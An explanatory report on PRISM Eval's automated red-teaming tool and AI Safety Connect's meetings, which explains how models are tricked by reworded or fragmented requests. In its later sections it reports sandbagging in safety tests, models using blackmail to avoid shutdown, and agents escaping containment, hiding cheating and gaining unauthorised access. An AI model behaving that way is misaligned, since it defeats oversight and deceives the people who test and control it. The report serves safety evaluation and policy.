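# PRISM Eval and AI Safety Connect: what the founders of The Future Society built next

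## The Future Society and its two founders

The Future Society (TFS) is a nonprofit think tank that works on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and international agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Nicolas Miailhe co-founded it in 2014 at the Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard's school of public policy, and was its chief executive until December 2023. Cyrus Hodes, an investor and policy adviser, led some of its early work on AI and is often listed as its other co-founder.

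Miailhe has since co-founded PRISM Eval, a Paris startup that tests language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) for harmful or unsafe behaviour. He and Hodes also started AI Safety Connect (AISC), a series of meetings on the dangers of advanced AI that runs alongside intergovernmental AI summits and the United Nations General Assembly.

### From Harvard to Europe

The organisation began under the name "The Future Society at Harvard Kennedy School". AI became a programme of its own in 2015, when Miailhe co-founded the AI Initiative inside it, according to Tufts Global Leadership, a programme at Tufts University near Boston. The OECD, on its speaker page *Nicolas Miailhe*, names three themes in the think tank's later work: the global governance of AI, responsible AI for development, and AI and the rule of law. (The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries,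 and it wrote one of the first sets of AI principles that governments endorsed.)

TFS's practical help to governments included supporting the drafting of Rwanda's national AI policy, which the country's Cabinet approved on 20 April 2023. TFS also launched an online course on AI and justice with UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. More than 4,400 people from over 140 countries registered for it. The Future Society's page *Niki Iliadis*, about the head of its international programme, lists both projects.

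TFS also organises the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, which despite its name moves from city to city. The fourth edition met at the European Parliament in Brussels in December 2022, and the fifth met in Washington a year later. The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) reports that the seventh brought 140 people to London on 4 December 2025, with the OECD and UNESCO as partners and an opening reception at the House of Lords. Miailhe was still chief executive for the Brussels and Washington editions, so he had already run large meetings of officials and experts before he and Hodes started their own.

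TFS's focus has changed over the years. The Washington roundtable dealt with foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that chatbots run on. More recent TFS publications cover AI incidents, preparation for an AI crisis, and red lines, which are proposed international bans on certain AI uses or behaviours. PRISM Eval and AISC belong to this later phase, in which the main worry is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

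Europe has become a second base for The Future Society (TFS), whose *Press Room* page describes it as an independent nonprofit "based in the US and Europe". In the United States it is a tax-exempt charity that files yearly returns, which ProPublica indexes under *Future Society Inc*. European AI governance is one of its main programmes, and in Brussels it focuses mainly on the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. It also helped prepare the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. According to its *Citizens and Experts Unite*, TFS led a consultation of more than 200 experts while partner organisations gathered the views of over 10,000 citizens.

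Nicolas Moës, an economist, is now executive director of TFS. According to the World Economic Forum's profile *Nicolas Moës*, he worked on drafting the AI Act and on the mechanisms for enforcing it, and he represents Belgium on international and European committees that write technical standards for AI. His expertise is in European regulation, whereas Miailhe came to the field from business and strategy.

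### Two careers in AI policy

Before Harvard, Miailhe was regional director for South Asia at Safran Sagem, an aerospace and defence company. While at TFS, he joined the expert group that developed the OECD's AI Principles, and then the group that succeeded it. He also represented civil society on the steering committee of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that draws on outside experts. He co-led GPAI's committee on climate action and biodiversity.

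Hodes has more of a background in finance. The OECD's profile *Cyrus Hodes* lists him as a former partner at the Silicon Valley investment firm FoundersX Ventures and as co-founder of several companies. At TFS he led projects on the global governance of AI, including the Global Data Access Framework. He then advised the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, and for two years he convened a roundtable on AI governance at the World Government Summit, the Emirates' annual gathering of officials and business leaders.

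Hodes sat on many of the same bodies as Miailhe. He belonged to the OECD's expert group and GPAI's climate committee. The Federation of American Scientists' profile *Cyrus Hodes* also lists a GPAI group on pandemic response and an international panel of the European Parliament's office for assessing science and technology. According to the *Cyrus Hodes* page of the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai, he leads a project at the school on preparedness for AI risks and co-leads one at GPAI on the safety of generative AI. Biographies like these usually come from the people they describe. Committee membership is easy to confirm, but it is weak evidence of how much a member shaped the committee's work.

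His best-known company is Stability AI, the firm behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2023, Hodes sued its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, alleging that Mostaque had deceived him into selling a 15% stake for $100 three months before the startup reached a $1 billion valuation, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Stability AI cofounder sold stake now worth over $500 million for $100*. Mostaque and the company disputed the allegations, according to Fortune (2024). A complaint in Delaware's Court of Chancery alleges fraud and breach of fiduciary duty, according to Lexis Legal News. The case was still running in June 2026, when a judge ruled on which text messages between two spouses the parties could obtain, according to Mealey's, in *Spousal Privilege Protects Some Texts In $100 Stability AI Shares Sale Case* (2026). The defendants are Mostaque and two Stability companies, and the dispute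 does not involve TFS or AISC.

Miailhe left the leadership of TFS in December 2023, according to the profile *Nico Miailhe* at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. There is no firm date for when Hodes did. The OECD describes his TFS work in the past tense, while the Foresight Institute's undated profile, *Cyrus Hodes*, calls him a senior adviser to the organisation. It is unclear whether either man holds a formal position at TFS today.

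### Who founded what

Miailhe's role in founding TFS is well documented, but sources differ on Hodes's. The Dubai school credits him with co-founding TFS. *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* does too, in Communications of the ACM, a magazine published by the main professional society for computer scientists. The OECD credits him more narrowly with co-founding the AI Initiative within TFS. Both can be true, since a small organisation's founders often start its first programmes. But the AI Initiative dates from 2015, and there is less evidence for Hodes's role in 2014 than for Miailhe's.

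PRISM Eval started in 2024, soon after Miailhe stepped down at TFS. MATS lists him as the company's co-founder and chief executive, and says it works on evaluation, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend). Of the two TFS founders, only Miailhe has a documented role there.

Accounts differ over who founded AISC. Communications of the ACM credits Hodes and Miailhe equally. Just Security, in its author page *Cyrus Hodes*, calls Hodes "the Founder", and Populer, in *About AI Safety Connect (AISC)*, says Hodes founded the series in 2024 and Miailhe co-founded it. AISC's own press release, which Electronics Media published as *AI Safety Connect advances the discussion around AI risks*, settles most of the disagreement by calling both men co-founders and dating the launch to early 2025, during the Paris summit. Populer's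 date could refer to the months of preparation, though the same page also dates the Paris summit to February 2024, a year too early. The safest reading is that the two men founded AISC jointly and held its first meeting in February 2025. Hodes may have had the idea first, but no account describes how they divided the work.

### Testing for safety and agreeing on what it means

PRISM Eval works on a technical problem, the robustness of language models, which is how reliably a model keeps to its safety rules when someone tries to make it break them. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, but a model sometimes complies if the user rewords the request, hides it in a story or spreads it over several messages. Testers probe robustness by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its makers can fix the faults.

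Getting a forbidden answer from a model proves that it has a weakness. But testers cannot try every possible request, so getting none shows only that they did not find a weakness with the effort they made. A buyer who sees only a good score therefore cannot tell whether the model is robust or the test was weak.

Specialists still regard their tools as unreliable. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research organisation that also helped to organise AISC's New York meeting, brought nearly 200 people from companies, universities and governments to a workshop in South Korea. Its summary, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), lists several faults in current methods. Testers often run a model with a fraction of the computing power it has in real use, so they may miss what it can do. Some benchmarks rely on human experts to grade models that already outperform them. Models can also learn to evade probes,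 which are detectors that read a model's internal activity.

AISC addresses a different problem, which better instruments would not solve. People who talk about safe AI do not all have the same harm in mind. Communications of the ACM reported on speakers in New York whose concerns differed. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and he described work on thresholds for unacceptable biological and cybersecurity risks. Coco Zhou of the Chinese cloud company UCloud said her customers worried most about leaks of private data. Deval Pandya, an adviser to Canada's AI safety institute, said the institute chose to study synthetic content because similar bodies had neglected it. A model could meet a standard based on any one of these concerns and fail standards based on the others.

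An agreement would have to settle which harms count, how much risk is acceptable and who does the checking. Competition makes that harder, because a country or company that adopts strict rules alone may fear losing business to rivals with looser ones. Hodes argued in the AISC press release that AI safety had become a diplomatic issue and needed the kind of cooperation that governs nuclear security or climate change. The incentives are similar, since in all three cases one party's restraint protects little if others carry on. The comparison is weaker on verification, because nuclear inspectors can measure enriched uranium and climate negotiators can count tonnes of carbon dioxide, but there is no agreed unit for the safety of a language model, so any treaty would rely heavily on tests of the kind that PRISM Eval sells.

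### The AI summits and the UN's high-level week

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The second was held in Seoul in May 2024. France hosted the third in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 (Neuillé, 2025, *From Safety To Action*), and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Geneva is due to hold the next in 2027, according to CyberPeace's *India's Technological Conscience in the Wake of AI Impact Summit, 2026*. Governments usually close a summit with a declaration, and the New Delhi Declaration is not binding.

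Safety was the theme at Bletchley, but later hosts moved away from it. In Paris, leaders talked mostly about innovation and faster progress, and many civil society groups were bitterly disappointed with the final declaration, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. In New Delhi, the stated goal was "demonstrable impact", and panels discussed how to spread AI in finance, healthcare and agriculture, according to Koh's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. In *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), Brookings also saw AI adoption replacing safety as the organising idea.

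Discussion of the gravest risks continued in Paris, but much of it took place at side events, some of which dealt with the loss of human control over AI. AISC held its first meeting around that summit, when the people its organisers wanted to reach were already in town. However, organisers of side events have no share in drafting the official declaration and can only hope to influence the people who do.

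The UN General Assembly offers a broader audience, since all 193 member states belong to it. Each September, heads of state and government, or their ministers, travel to New York for its high-level week, where they give speeches and hold many smaller meetings nearby. AISC met there in September 2025. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #82*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, that AI was a major topic among the leaders at the Assembly a year later. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, opposes formal structures for governing AI worldwide. But it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which Brookings took as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation.

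## PRISM Eval and the testing of language models

PRISM Eval sells software that automates red teaming. Its Behavior Elicitation Tool (BET) is an AI system that sends requests to a language model and looks for answers the model should have refused to give. The first product in the line was BET Eval, according to *PRISM Eval and CEA-List, Winners of the AI Security Challenge*, an article in the French trade publication ActuIA.

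The intended buyers are companies that build models and companies that put other firms' models into their own products. *Behavior Elicitation Tool*, the makers' entry in the OECD's public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, describes BET as a tool that developers can run during training, during fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose) and again when the model goes into use. BET can also test the software around a model, such as the operator's standing instructions, the documents the model can look up and the filters that screen its answers. A bank that rents a model for customer service would care more about how the whole system works than about the model alone.

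The makers contrast BET with static benchmarks, which use the same questions for every model. A fixed list makes comparison easy, but a developer can train a model to pass those questions without making it safer. BET is harder to game because it adapts its requests to each model, but two models then face different requests, and a comparison is fair only if BET tests both equally hard. The makers also claim that BET maps a model's "complete behavioral landscape", though no tool can try every request. The OECD does not vet the entries in its catalogue, and nobody has added a use case to BET's entry.

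### How a red-teaming test works

A test begins with a precise definition of what the model should refuse to do, because a vague one like "dangerous chemistry advice" would cover much of a school textbook. The tester then sends many requests, judges each answer against the definition and reports the failures. The developer can retrain the model or tighten its filters, then test again.

Testers need to put the same question to a model more than once because developers usually build some randomness into its answers. A model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) lists this variability among the uncertainties in AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons.

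Bloom, a testing tool from the AI company Anthropic, follows similar steps. According to Anthropic's documentation, it works out what the behaviour being tested would look like, generates scenarios, plays them out with the model and scores each conversation from 0 to 10. Anthropic used it to test 16 models for tendencies such as self-preservation, a different concern from misuse by a user. It counted a score of 7 or more as showing the behaviour and reported the share of conversations that reached it. A lower threshold would have produced more failures from the same conversations, so a failure rate means little unless the tester also publishes the rule for judging.

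BET Eval measures how many attempts it takes to get a harmful answer. Amazon had its Nova models tested with PRISM Eval's tool in 2025, and Amazon Science's *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier’s safety* calls this measure "steps to elicit". A higher number is better for the developer because it suggests an attacker would have to work harder.

That number can't be converted directly into a failure rate, because BET Eval's attempts grow more sophisticated as the test goes on, which changes the chance of success from one attempt to the next. If every attempt had the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the first success would take 1/p attempts on average, and an average of 20 attempts would mean a failure rate of 5%. The count is also incomplete when the tester stops before any attempt succeeds, because the tester then knows only the minimum number of attempts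 an attacker would need.

The Amazon test covered several kinds of harm, including weapons, violent and non-violent crime, defamation and hate. Amazon did not have access to the test prompts, which made it harder to prepare the model for them. The security company ActiveFence also tested one Nova model by hand for Amazon and reported the share of answers it flagged as unsafe. Amazon's models did better than the competitors' in both exercises. But Amazon was publishing results about its own product, and it offered every model in the BET Eval comparison through its cloud service. It did not release the requests, so outsiders cannot check whether the tool tested each model equally hard.

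### The defence ministry's challenge

PRISM Eval's main public award came from the French defence ministry, which ran a competition called "Sécurisation de l'IA" ("Securing AI"). The ministry's Defence Innovation Agency and COMCYBER, the military command for cyber defence, asked companies and laboratories for ways to protect AI systems and detect attacks on them. More than ten took part, from start-ups to large industrial groups, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Sécurisation de l’intelligence artificielle* (2025).

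The jury also included specialists from the ministry's AI agency and its procurement directorate. It chose two winners: PRISM Eval, for the BET suite, and CEA-List, a digital technology institute within France's atomic energy commission (CEA). They received their prizes on 30 April 2025.

The ministry listed three kinds of failure that BET Eval tests for:

- the model produces malicious or dangerous content;
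- someone extracts sensitive information from it without permission;
- someone gets around its guardrails, the rules and filters meant to keep it within bounds.

These can overlap, since a person may get around the guardrails to obtain dangerous content. Information leaks need separate attention because the leaked text may look harmless. A chatbot with access to internal files might reveal a unit's travel schedule, which a filter for violent or hateful language would not catch. The ministry named its own chatbot, GenIAlly, as an example of a system that uses language models, but did not say that PRISM Eval had tested it.

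BET Eval finds faults but does not fix them. At the time of the award, the company was developing companion tools to protect models against the attacks that BET Eval simulates. It is unclear whether the company released them.

The prize shows that military specialists found the approach promising. It is weaker evidence of how well BET works, because the ministry did not publish the jury's criteria or any test results. Its announcement also did not mention prize money or a contract, so the award does not make the ministry a customer.

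### Proof compared with trial and error

CEA-List won for its work on a different kind of AI, systems that classify images. An enemy could alter an image too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that the system might, in ActuIA's example, mistake a civilian vehicle for a hostile one. CEA-List's tool PyRAT searches for a mathematical proof that this cannot happen.

The method is called formal verification. The user picks an image x and a limit ε on how much each pixel may change. The verifier tries to prove that the system gives the same label to every image x′ for which |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i. There are too many such images to test one at a time, so a verifier typically treats them as a set and calculates the range of outputs that the set could produce. If the correct label scores highest throughout that range, no change within the limit can alter the label.

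The guarantee covers only the images and the limit that the user chose. A sticker on the vehicle would change some pixels by much more than ε. CEA-List offers a second tool, PARTICUL, for such cases. Unlike PyRAT, PARTICUL provides no proof. It learns which parts recur across a set of images and gives each new image a confidence score, and a low score can be a sign of tampering.

Formal verification is much harder to apply to the failures that BET Eval looks for. A small change to a pixel is easy to define, but a small change in meaning is harder to define, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence while a complete rewording can leave its meaning intact. No formula defines a dangerous answer either, since the same paragraph about a toxin may be fine in a medical lesson and harmful elsewhere. Language models are also usually far larger than image classifiers, which makes the calculations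 harder. PRISM Eval therefore has to search by trial. It can examine a much wider range of behaviour than PyRAT can, but it cannot prove that it has found every failure.

### What a clean result can show

Even when a test finds no failures, testers can use statistics to estimate how high a model's failure rate could plausibly be. In a hypothetical example, a tester draws 300 requests at random from a large pool, and the model refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0099, or just under 1%.

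After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean trials, and lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000. A 1% rate can matter a great deal in a popular product, where 10,000 requests of this kind would lead to about 100 failures.

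Even that limit depends on the quality of the requests and the grading. If the 300 requests were really 30 requests in ten wordings each, and the model responded to all ten wordings in the same way, the tester would have only 30 independent trials and the limit would rise to about 10%. A judge that missed one failure in five would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.25%. MLCommons warned in an early version of its benchmark that results could differ considerably from a model's real behaviour, because the prompts were selected from an infinite range of possibilities and automatic grading made errors.

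A determined attacker weakens the assurance further, most simply by trying again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. But 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and 300 attempts, which software can make quickly and cheaply, have a 95% chance.

Attackers also do not choose their requests at random. The 1% limit is an average over the tester's pool, so the pool can meet it and still contain requests that work every time. If one request in every thousand were like that, a random test of 300 would miss all of them about 74% of the time. An attacker who found one could use it repeatedly and publish it for others. The clean result would still be correct for random requests, but the developer could not rely on it to rule out such an attack.

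A tool that adapts its requests, as BET does, behaves more like an attacker and is more likely to find such weak points. But its trials are not independent draws from a fixed pool, so the rule of three does not apply. A developer who wants to estimate both how often a model fails in everyday use and how well it resists attack needs two different tests. MLCommons, too, has a separate draft benchmark for how much a model's safety declines under attack.

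Results also go out of date, because attackers think of new methods and the developer may update the model. Amazon Science called its own results a "point-in-time snapshot" and said the company would keep testing regularly.

### Founders, clients and funding

At least three people co-founded PRISM Eval. Miailhe became its chief executive. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi created BET and presented it at the Paris summit, according to MATS's *Quentin Feuillade-Montixi*. He had earlier worked as a contractor for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. He also did independent red teaming for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to his profile, *Quentin FEUILLADE--MONTIXI*. A third co-founder, Tom David, was director of governance, according to his funding request, *Hiring AI policy collaborators to prepare France AI Action Summit*. He was asking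 for money to pay two assistants for his policy work, not to fund the company.

Feuillade-Montixi is now founding a company called WeaveMind. David is now chief executive of the GPAI Policy Lab, a French organisation that works on international cooperation over AI security, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Tom David*. (GPAI here stands for general-purpose AI, not the Global Partnership on AI, in which Miailhe and Hodes took part.) PRISM Eval released BET's original code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and Feuillade-Montixi now develops his own version independently, as he explains in *BET (Behavior Elicitation Tool)*.

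Amazon is the only model developer known by name to have used BET Eval. It did not say whether it paid. Miailhe said at the time that he wanted a long-term partnership and hoped to make BET available to other model providers, but there is no public sign that a second provider has used it.

The company also worked with MLCommons, a consortium with more than 125 members and affiliates. In February 2025 MLCommons released a French version of its AILuminate benchmark, with over 24,000 test prompts in twelve hazard categories. In the announcement by MLCommons (2025), Miailhe said that PRISM Eval supported the work with BET, but he did not explain how. The benchmark's main paper, *AILuminate* (2025), by Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, lists Feuillade-Montixi among its many authors. These sources suggest that PRISM Eval made a real technical contribution, but they do not show that it sold anything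 to MLCommons.

PRISM Eval published a leaderboard for the Paris summit. The French government's *AI Action Summit* (2024) lists the project among 35 from several countries that France had selected in advance. The selection brought publicity, but the government did not announce a grant to the company.

No available source names an investor in PRISM Eval or gives its revenue, prices or staff size. The sources also do not show whether the company was still active in late 2026. An undated OECD profile lists Miailhe as its chief executive, and the last dated account of a customer using BET Eval is Amazon's, from May 2025. The co-founders' other ventures do not show that PRISM Eval closed, since people can start a new organisation while keeping an old one open.

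## AI Safety Connect's meetings, from Paris to New York

AISC holds a large meeting about every six months, alternating between the AI summits and the UN General Assembly. The first four were in Paris in February 2025, New York in September 2025, New Delhi in February 2026 and New York in September 2026. In New Delhi, Miailhe said that safety discussions needed "a faster tempo", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He expected the next summit meeting to be in Switzerland in 2027.

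Guests come by invitation. The programme is mostly panels and speeches, with demonstrations of safety tools and small workshops. For the main day in New Delhi, AI Safety Connect scheduled high-level discussions in the morning, separate technical and policy tracks in the afternoon, and then dinner. Asianet Newsable reported that the tools on show included model evaluation platforms and child safety testing systems.

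AISC also runs closed-door workshops, some of them between the main meetings. One in New York on 13 October 2025 was limited to ten people and tested ways for rival AI companies to coordinate, according to AI Safety Connect's *AI Safety Frontier Lab Coordination Workshop*. AI Safety Connect's *Frontier Labs AI Safety Workshop* describes another in Singapore, co-hosted by a government agency there. It was for experts from "eastern and western" AI companies and universities, and its subjects included evaluation standards and crisis response. The organisers wanted participants to develop a common vocabulary and some trust before work on the second version of the Singapore Consensus, an international list of research priorities in AI safety.

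A company is more likely to admit a fault in a workshop with nine other people than in a hall with reporters. But outsiders cannot tell whether the companies in these workshops agreed on anything, and almost all of the public record of AISC's meetings comes from the panels.

### Paris, February 2025

The first meeting ran from 1:30pm to 10:30pm on Sunday 9 February, the day before the Paris summit opened. It covered how technical safety work and international governance affect each other, according to the OECD's list of events around the summit. Panels discussed international cooperation, safety at frontier AI companies, and coordination between AI safety institutes, the mostly government-backed bodies that study and test advanced models.

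IT Edge News named six speakers. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has spoken at all four meetings. Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn are also prominent in the Western debate about AI risk, and Xue Lan and Yi Zeng are leading Chinese experts on AI governance. Russell and Tallinn returned for the New Delhi meeting. The coverage includes no attendance figure and little about the discussion beyond a shared call for coordination, so it is unclear where the speakers disagreed.

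Most of it concerned the launch of GRASP (Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness), an online map of AI risks and the tools for dealing with them. Hodes led the project for the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, developed the map with Apart Research and the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance.

GRASP covers more than 80 types of risk and over 200 possible solutions. A user can start from a risk, such as automated cyberattacks, and look up measures against it, or filter the entries by sector. The risks fall into three groups: malicious use, poor design or misalignment, and unintended harm to society. The last group ranges from unemployment and discrimination to a decline in human thinking skills.

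GRASP built on the MIT AI Risk Repository, which already listed risks, by linking each risk to possible remedies. This is useful to an official who does not know which tools exist, but a tool's inclusion on the map does not show that it works.

### New York, September 2025

Electronics Media reported that AISC planned its second meeting for roughly 100 people from governments, UN agencies, AI companies, universities and civil society. The politicians who opened it agreed that countries could have both innovation and oversight, according to Communications of the ACM. S. Krishnan, the secretary of India's IT ministry, wanted AI to spread power more widely, with databases, algorithms and education open to everyone. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said that public trust "has to be earned". Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, said that any use of AI must respect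 human rights and humanitarian law.

The two keynote speakers were much gloomier. Bengio worried that AI would concentrate power in a few hands, that people would use it for cyberattacks or to make chemical and biological weapons, and that it might escape human control altogether. He said researchers "don't know how to design AI that won't harm people".

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, said, "Certain systems should not be built or deployed." He supported red lines on what AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can do. Scientists would have to share what they know with politicians, who would then have to agree on the limits. He rejected the idea that people can choose only the speed of AI development and not its direction.

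On the red-lines panel, Niki Iliadis of TFS then asked Aguirre whether such limits would stop innovation. He replied that unregulated development is not the same as progress, and pointed to nuclear technology, where diplomacy had helped to prevent the worst outcomes. The example shows that states can restrain a dangerous technology, but how much a limit would cost companies depends on what it prohibits. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would cost them almost nothing, whereas a limit on how capable agents may become would affect products that many of them want to sell.

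Aguirre also said there was "a very strong consensus" behind red lines. The third panelist, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, runs CeSIA and has campaigned for red lines. No opponent of them appears in the account of the discussion, so Aguirre's claim seems to have gone unchallenged.

On the company panel, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, called AISC and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance "young mechanisms" that would need contributions from outside industry as well as from companies.

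In the closing panel on safety institutes, Wan Sie Lee of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Qian Xiao of Tsinghua University in Beijing both wanted outside experts to review the institutes' research. This is a more modest kind of cooperation, because institutes can do it without a treaty and without agreeing on which risk matters most.

### New Delhi, February 2026

AISC held three events in three days in New Delhi. The largest was a full day at the Imperial Hotel on Wednesday 18 February, with about 250 people. AISC organised it with the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a scientific society that Russell directs. The date comes from AISC's event page, and the Indian news agency ANI also reported that the event was on Wednesday, though Miailhe later said on stage that it was on Tuesday.

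Hodes complained that the word "safety" was missing from the titles of such gatherings, and he feared that the subject was missing from their agendas too. Amitabh Kant, India's former chief negotiator at the G20, made the official summit's case for wider adoption at AISC's event. He said AI is not "fit for purpose" if women, farmers and students do not use it. Andrew Forrest, an Australian businessman and founder of the Minderoo Foundation, called it irresponsible "on a historical scale" to release powerful AI without regulation.

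Eileen Donahoe, a former US special envoy for digital freedom, tried to reconcile safety with adoption. She said that safety helps adoption because people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. Her argument is strongest for faults that users notice, such as wrong answers or leaked data. It is weaker for rare faults, because a chatbot could satisfy nearly all its customers and still help one of them build a weapon.

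Dick Schoof, the Dutch prime minister, spoke about middle powers, countries with economic or diplomatic weight that do not lead frontier AI development. He said they were "not powerless spectators", because together they make up most of the world economy and AI companies depend on a supply chain that spans many countries. Lucilla Sioli, director of the European AI Office, described voluntary codes of practice that help companies comply with EU rules, and said 27 companies had signed up.

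Bengio and Tallinn discussed where frontier AI was heading. Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype, invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic, and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Bengio expected AI to be capable of most human cognitive tasks within years. The Manila Times' *"GenAI risks overtake safety systems," says tech experts* (2026) reports that he also cited laboratory evidence of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability in a safety test. Sandbagging is a serious problem for testers because a low score could mean that a model lacks a dangerous skill or that it is hiding one. In other experiments, models had used blackmail to avoid being shut down.

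As a remedy, Bengio proposes a different kind of AI, which he is developing at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. It would have no goals of its own. It would respond to a question by estimating how likely each answer is, and its design would prevent it from stating falsehoods with high confidence. He admitted that the big companies were not prioritizing this approach because they were under pressure to produce results quickly.

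The next evening, 19 February, AISC and the advisory firm DGA Group brought companies together at the same hotel. AI Safety Connect's *Shared Responsibility* argues that a few frontier and cloud companies hold most of the resources, so their internal practices increasingly determine what safe AI means for everyone else. A few hours before the meeting, India's IT minister had announced voluntary commitments by AI companies. According to ANI's *AISC, DGA Group convene industry leaders to address frontier AI safety* (2026), Hodes welcomed the commitments but said they covered data insights and multilingual testing and left out harder matters, such as how companies assess risks before release and who is accountable for failures.

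People from ServiceNow, Mastercard and Google DeepMind discussed how companies make safety decisions as they increasingly test advanced systems in live use. A second panel, on the differences between national rules, included Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ANI relied on a press release that quoted the hosts and officials from the Indian state of Telangana, but none of these panellists. Telangana's IT minister said the state was already writing safety standards for its 40 million people.

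### A slowdown or better tests

Donahoe moderated the third event, a ministerial panel on 20 February at the Bharat Mandapam, the summit venue. She asked Tallinn how a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, could work in practice. His institute had published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that such AI can be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports building it.

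Tallinn said he worried less about how people use AI than about what the leading companies were building in their "cutthroat race". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both called for a slowdown at Davos a month earlier, he said, but neither could slow down alone. He said the United States was reluctant to step in because its economy relied on AI. Other countries did not understand the danger, in his view, but had enough people and economic power to force a change if they did.

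Tallinn also thought that the cost of frontier AI would make a ban easier to enforce, since nobody can run a project costing billions of dollars if it is illegal. That is plausible while only a few companies can afford to compete, but less so if the cost falls. He did not explain who would decide what counts as superintelligence, or how inspectors would recognise a forbidden project before it succeeded.

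The ministers wanted better tests and standards. Teo compared AI with the A380, an airliner so large that the next plane must wait for the disturbed air to settle before taking off. Engineers have to test for the safe distance, including in a tropical thunderstorm, because a transport minister cannot guess it, and airlines face difficulties if every airport sets a different one. She wanted AI standards that also work across borders. She hoped to see better testing tools within a year, along with an updated list of research priorities, because the Singapore Consensus had started to go out of date as soon as it appeared.

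Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, was more concerned with enforcement. Standards and laws are only "strong on paper", he said, unless an agency can apply them. Malaysia had used its 2025 chairmanship of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, to set up a regional AI safety network, and he wanted it to outlast the governments that created it. He named online fraud, scams and deepfakes as the immediate harms.

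Sangbu Kim, a World Bank vice-president, spoke about poorer countries that may not foresee new kinds of attack. He retold an East Asian story about a merchant whose spear can pierce any shield and another whose shield can stop any spear. He said that AI can strengthen both attack and defence, and that nobody knows how well the defence will hold. He wanted countries to learn from companies that already run red teams, and to pay for protection when they first design a system.

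Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, came closest to Tallinn's position. He said developers should "occasionally" slow down or pause so that people can test, monitor and audit their systems. This would let development continue between breaks, whereas Tallinn wanted development of superintelligence to stop until his institute's two conditions were met. Cormann's priority was incident reporting. Under a voluntary code that the G7 countries had agreed, 25 organisations in nine countries had already described how they manage AI risks. He wanted them to share failures and near misses next, and thought this could grow into an international response centre.

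Part of the difference comes from what each speaker can do. Singapore and Malaysia use AI that companies build elsewhere. They can require tests for products sold at home, but they cannot order an American company to stop its research. Their approach may be too slow. Teo said that turning science into policy takes a long time, and Donahoe noted that many safety specialists thought governments had only 12 to 24 months before AI advanced beyond their ability to evaluate it. Tallinn's slowdown would allow more time for the tests, but it would need American cooperation, and no serving US official was on the panel.

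### New York, September 2026

AISC held its fourth meeting, "Governing at the Speed of AI", at UN Headquarters. It invited about 300 people, including heads of state, ministers and technology executives, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (The Manila Times, 2026). The article does not give the attendance, which may have been lower.

On 23 September, Bengio described to the UN Security Council recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

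At the AISC meeting, Bengio said that serious danger arises when an AI has a goal its makers did not intend, enough ability to pursue it and an environment that lets it act. Cybersecurity and human monitoring deal mainly with the environment. Bengio thought both were necessary, but he expected sufficiently capable systems to get past them, perhaps by persuading a person to help. He therefore saw getting the goals right as the lasting solution. He believed researchers could do this and pointed to LawZero's work, though nobody has yet shown that the approach works for the most capable systems.

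Haoliang Xu, a senior official at the UN Development Programme, turned to liability. He cited reports that AI agents had gained unauthorised access to computer systems. If a person did that, he said, nobody would dismiss it as "unexpected behavior"; there would be an investigation and legal consequences. He wanted someone to be held responsible, but it is unclear who that should be, because the company that trained the model, the business that gave it access and the user who set the task may each have contributed.

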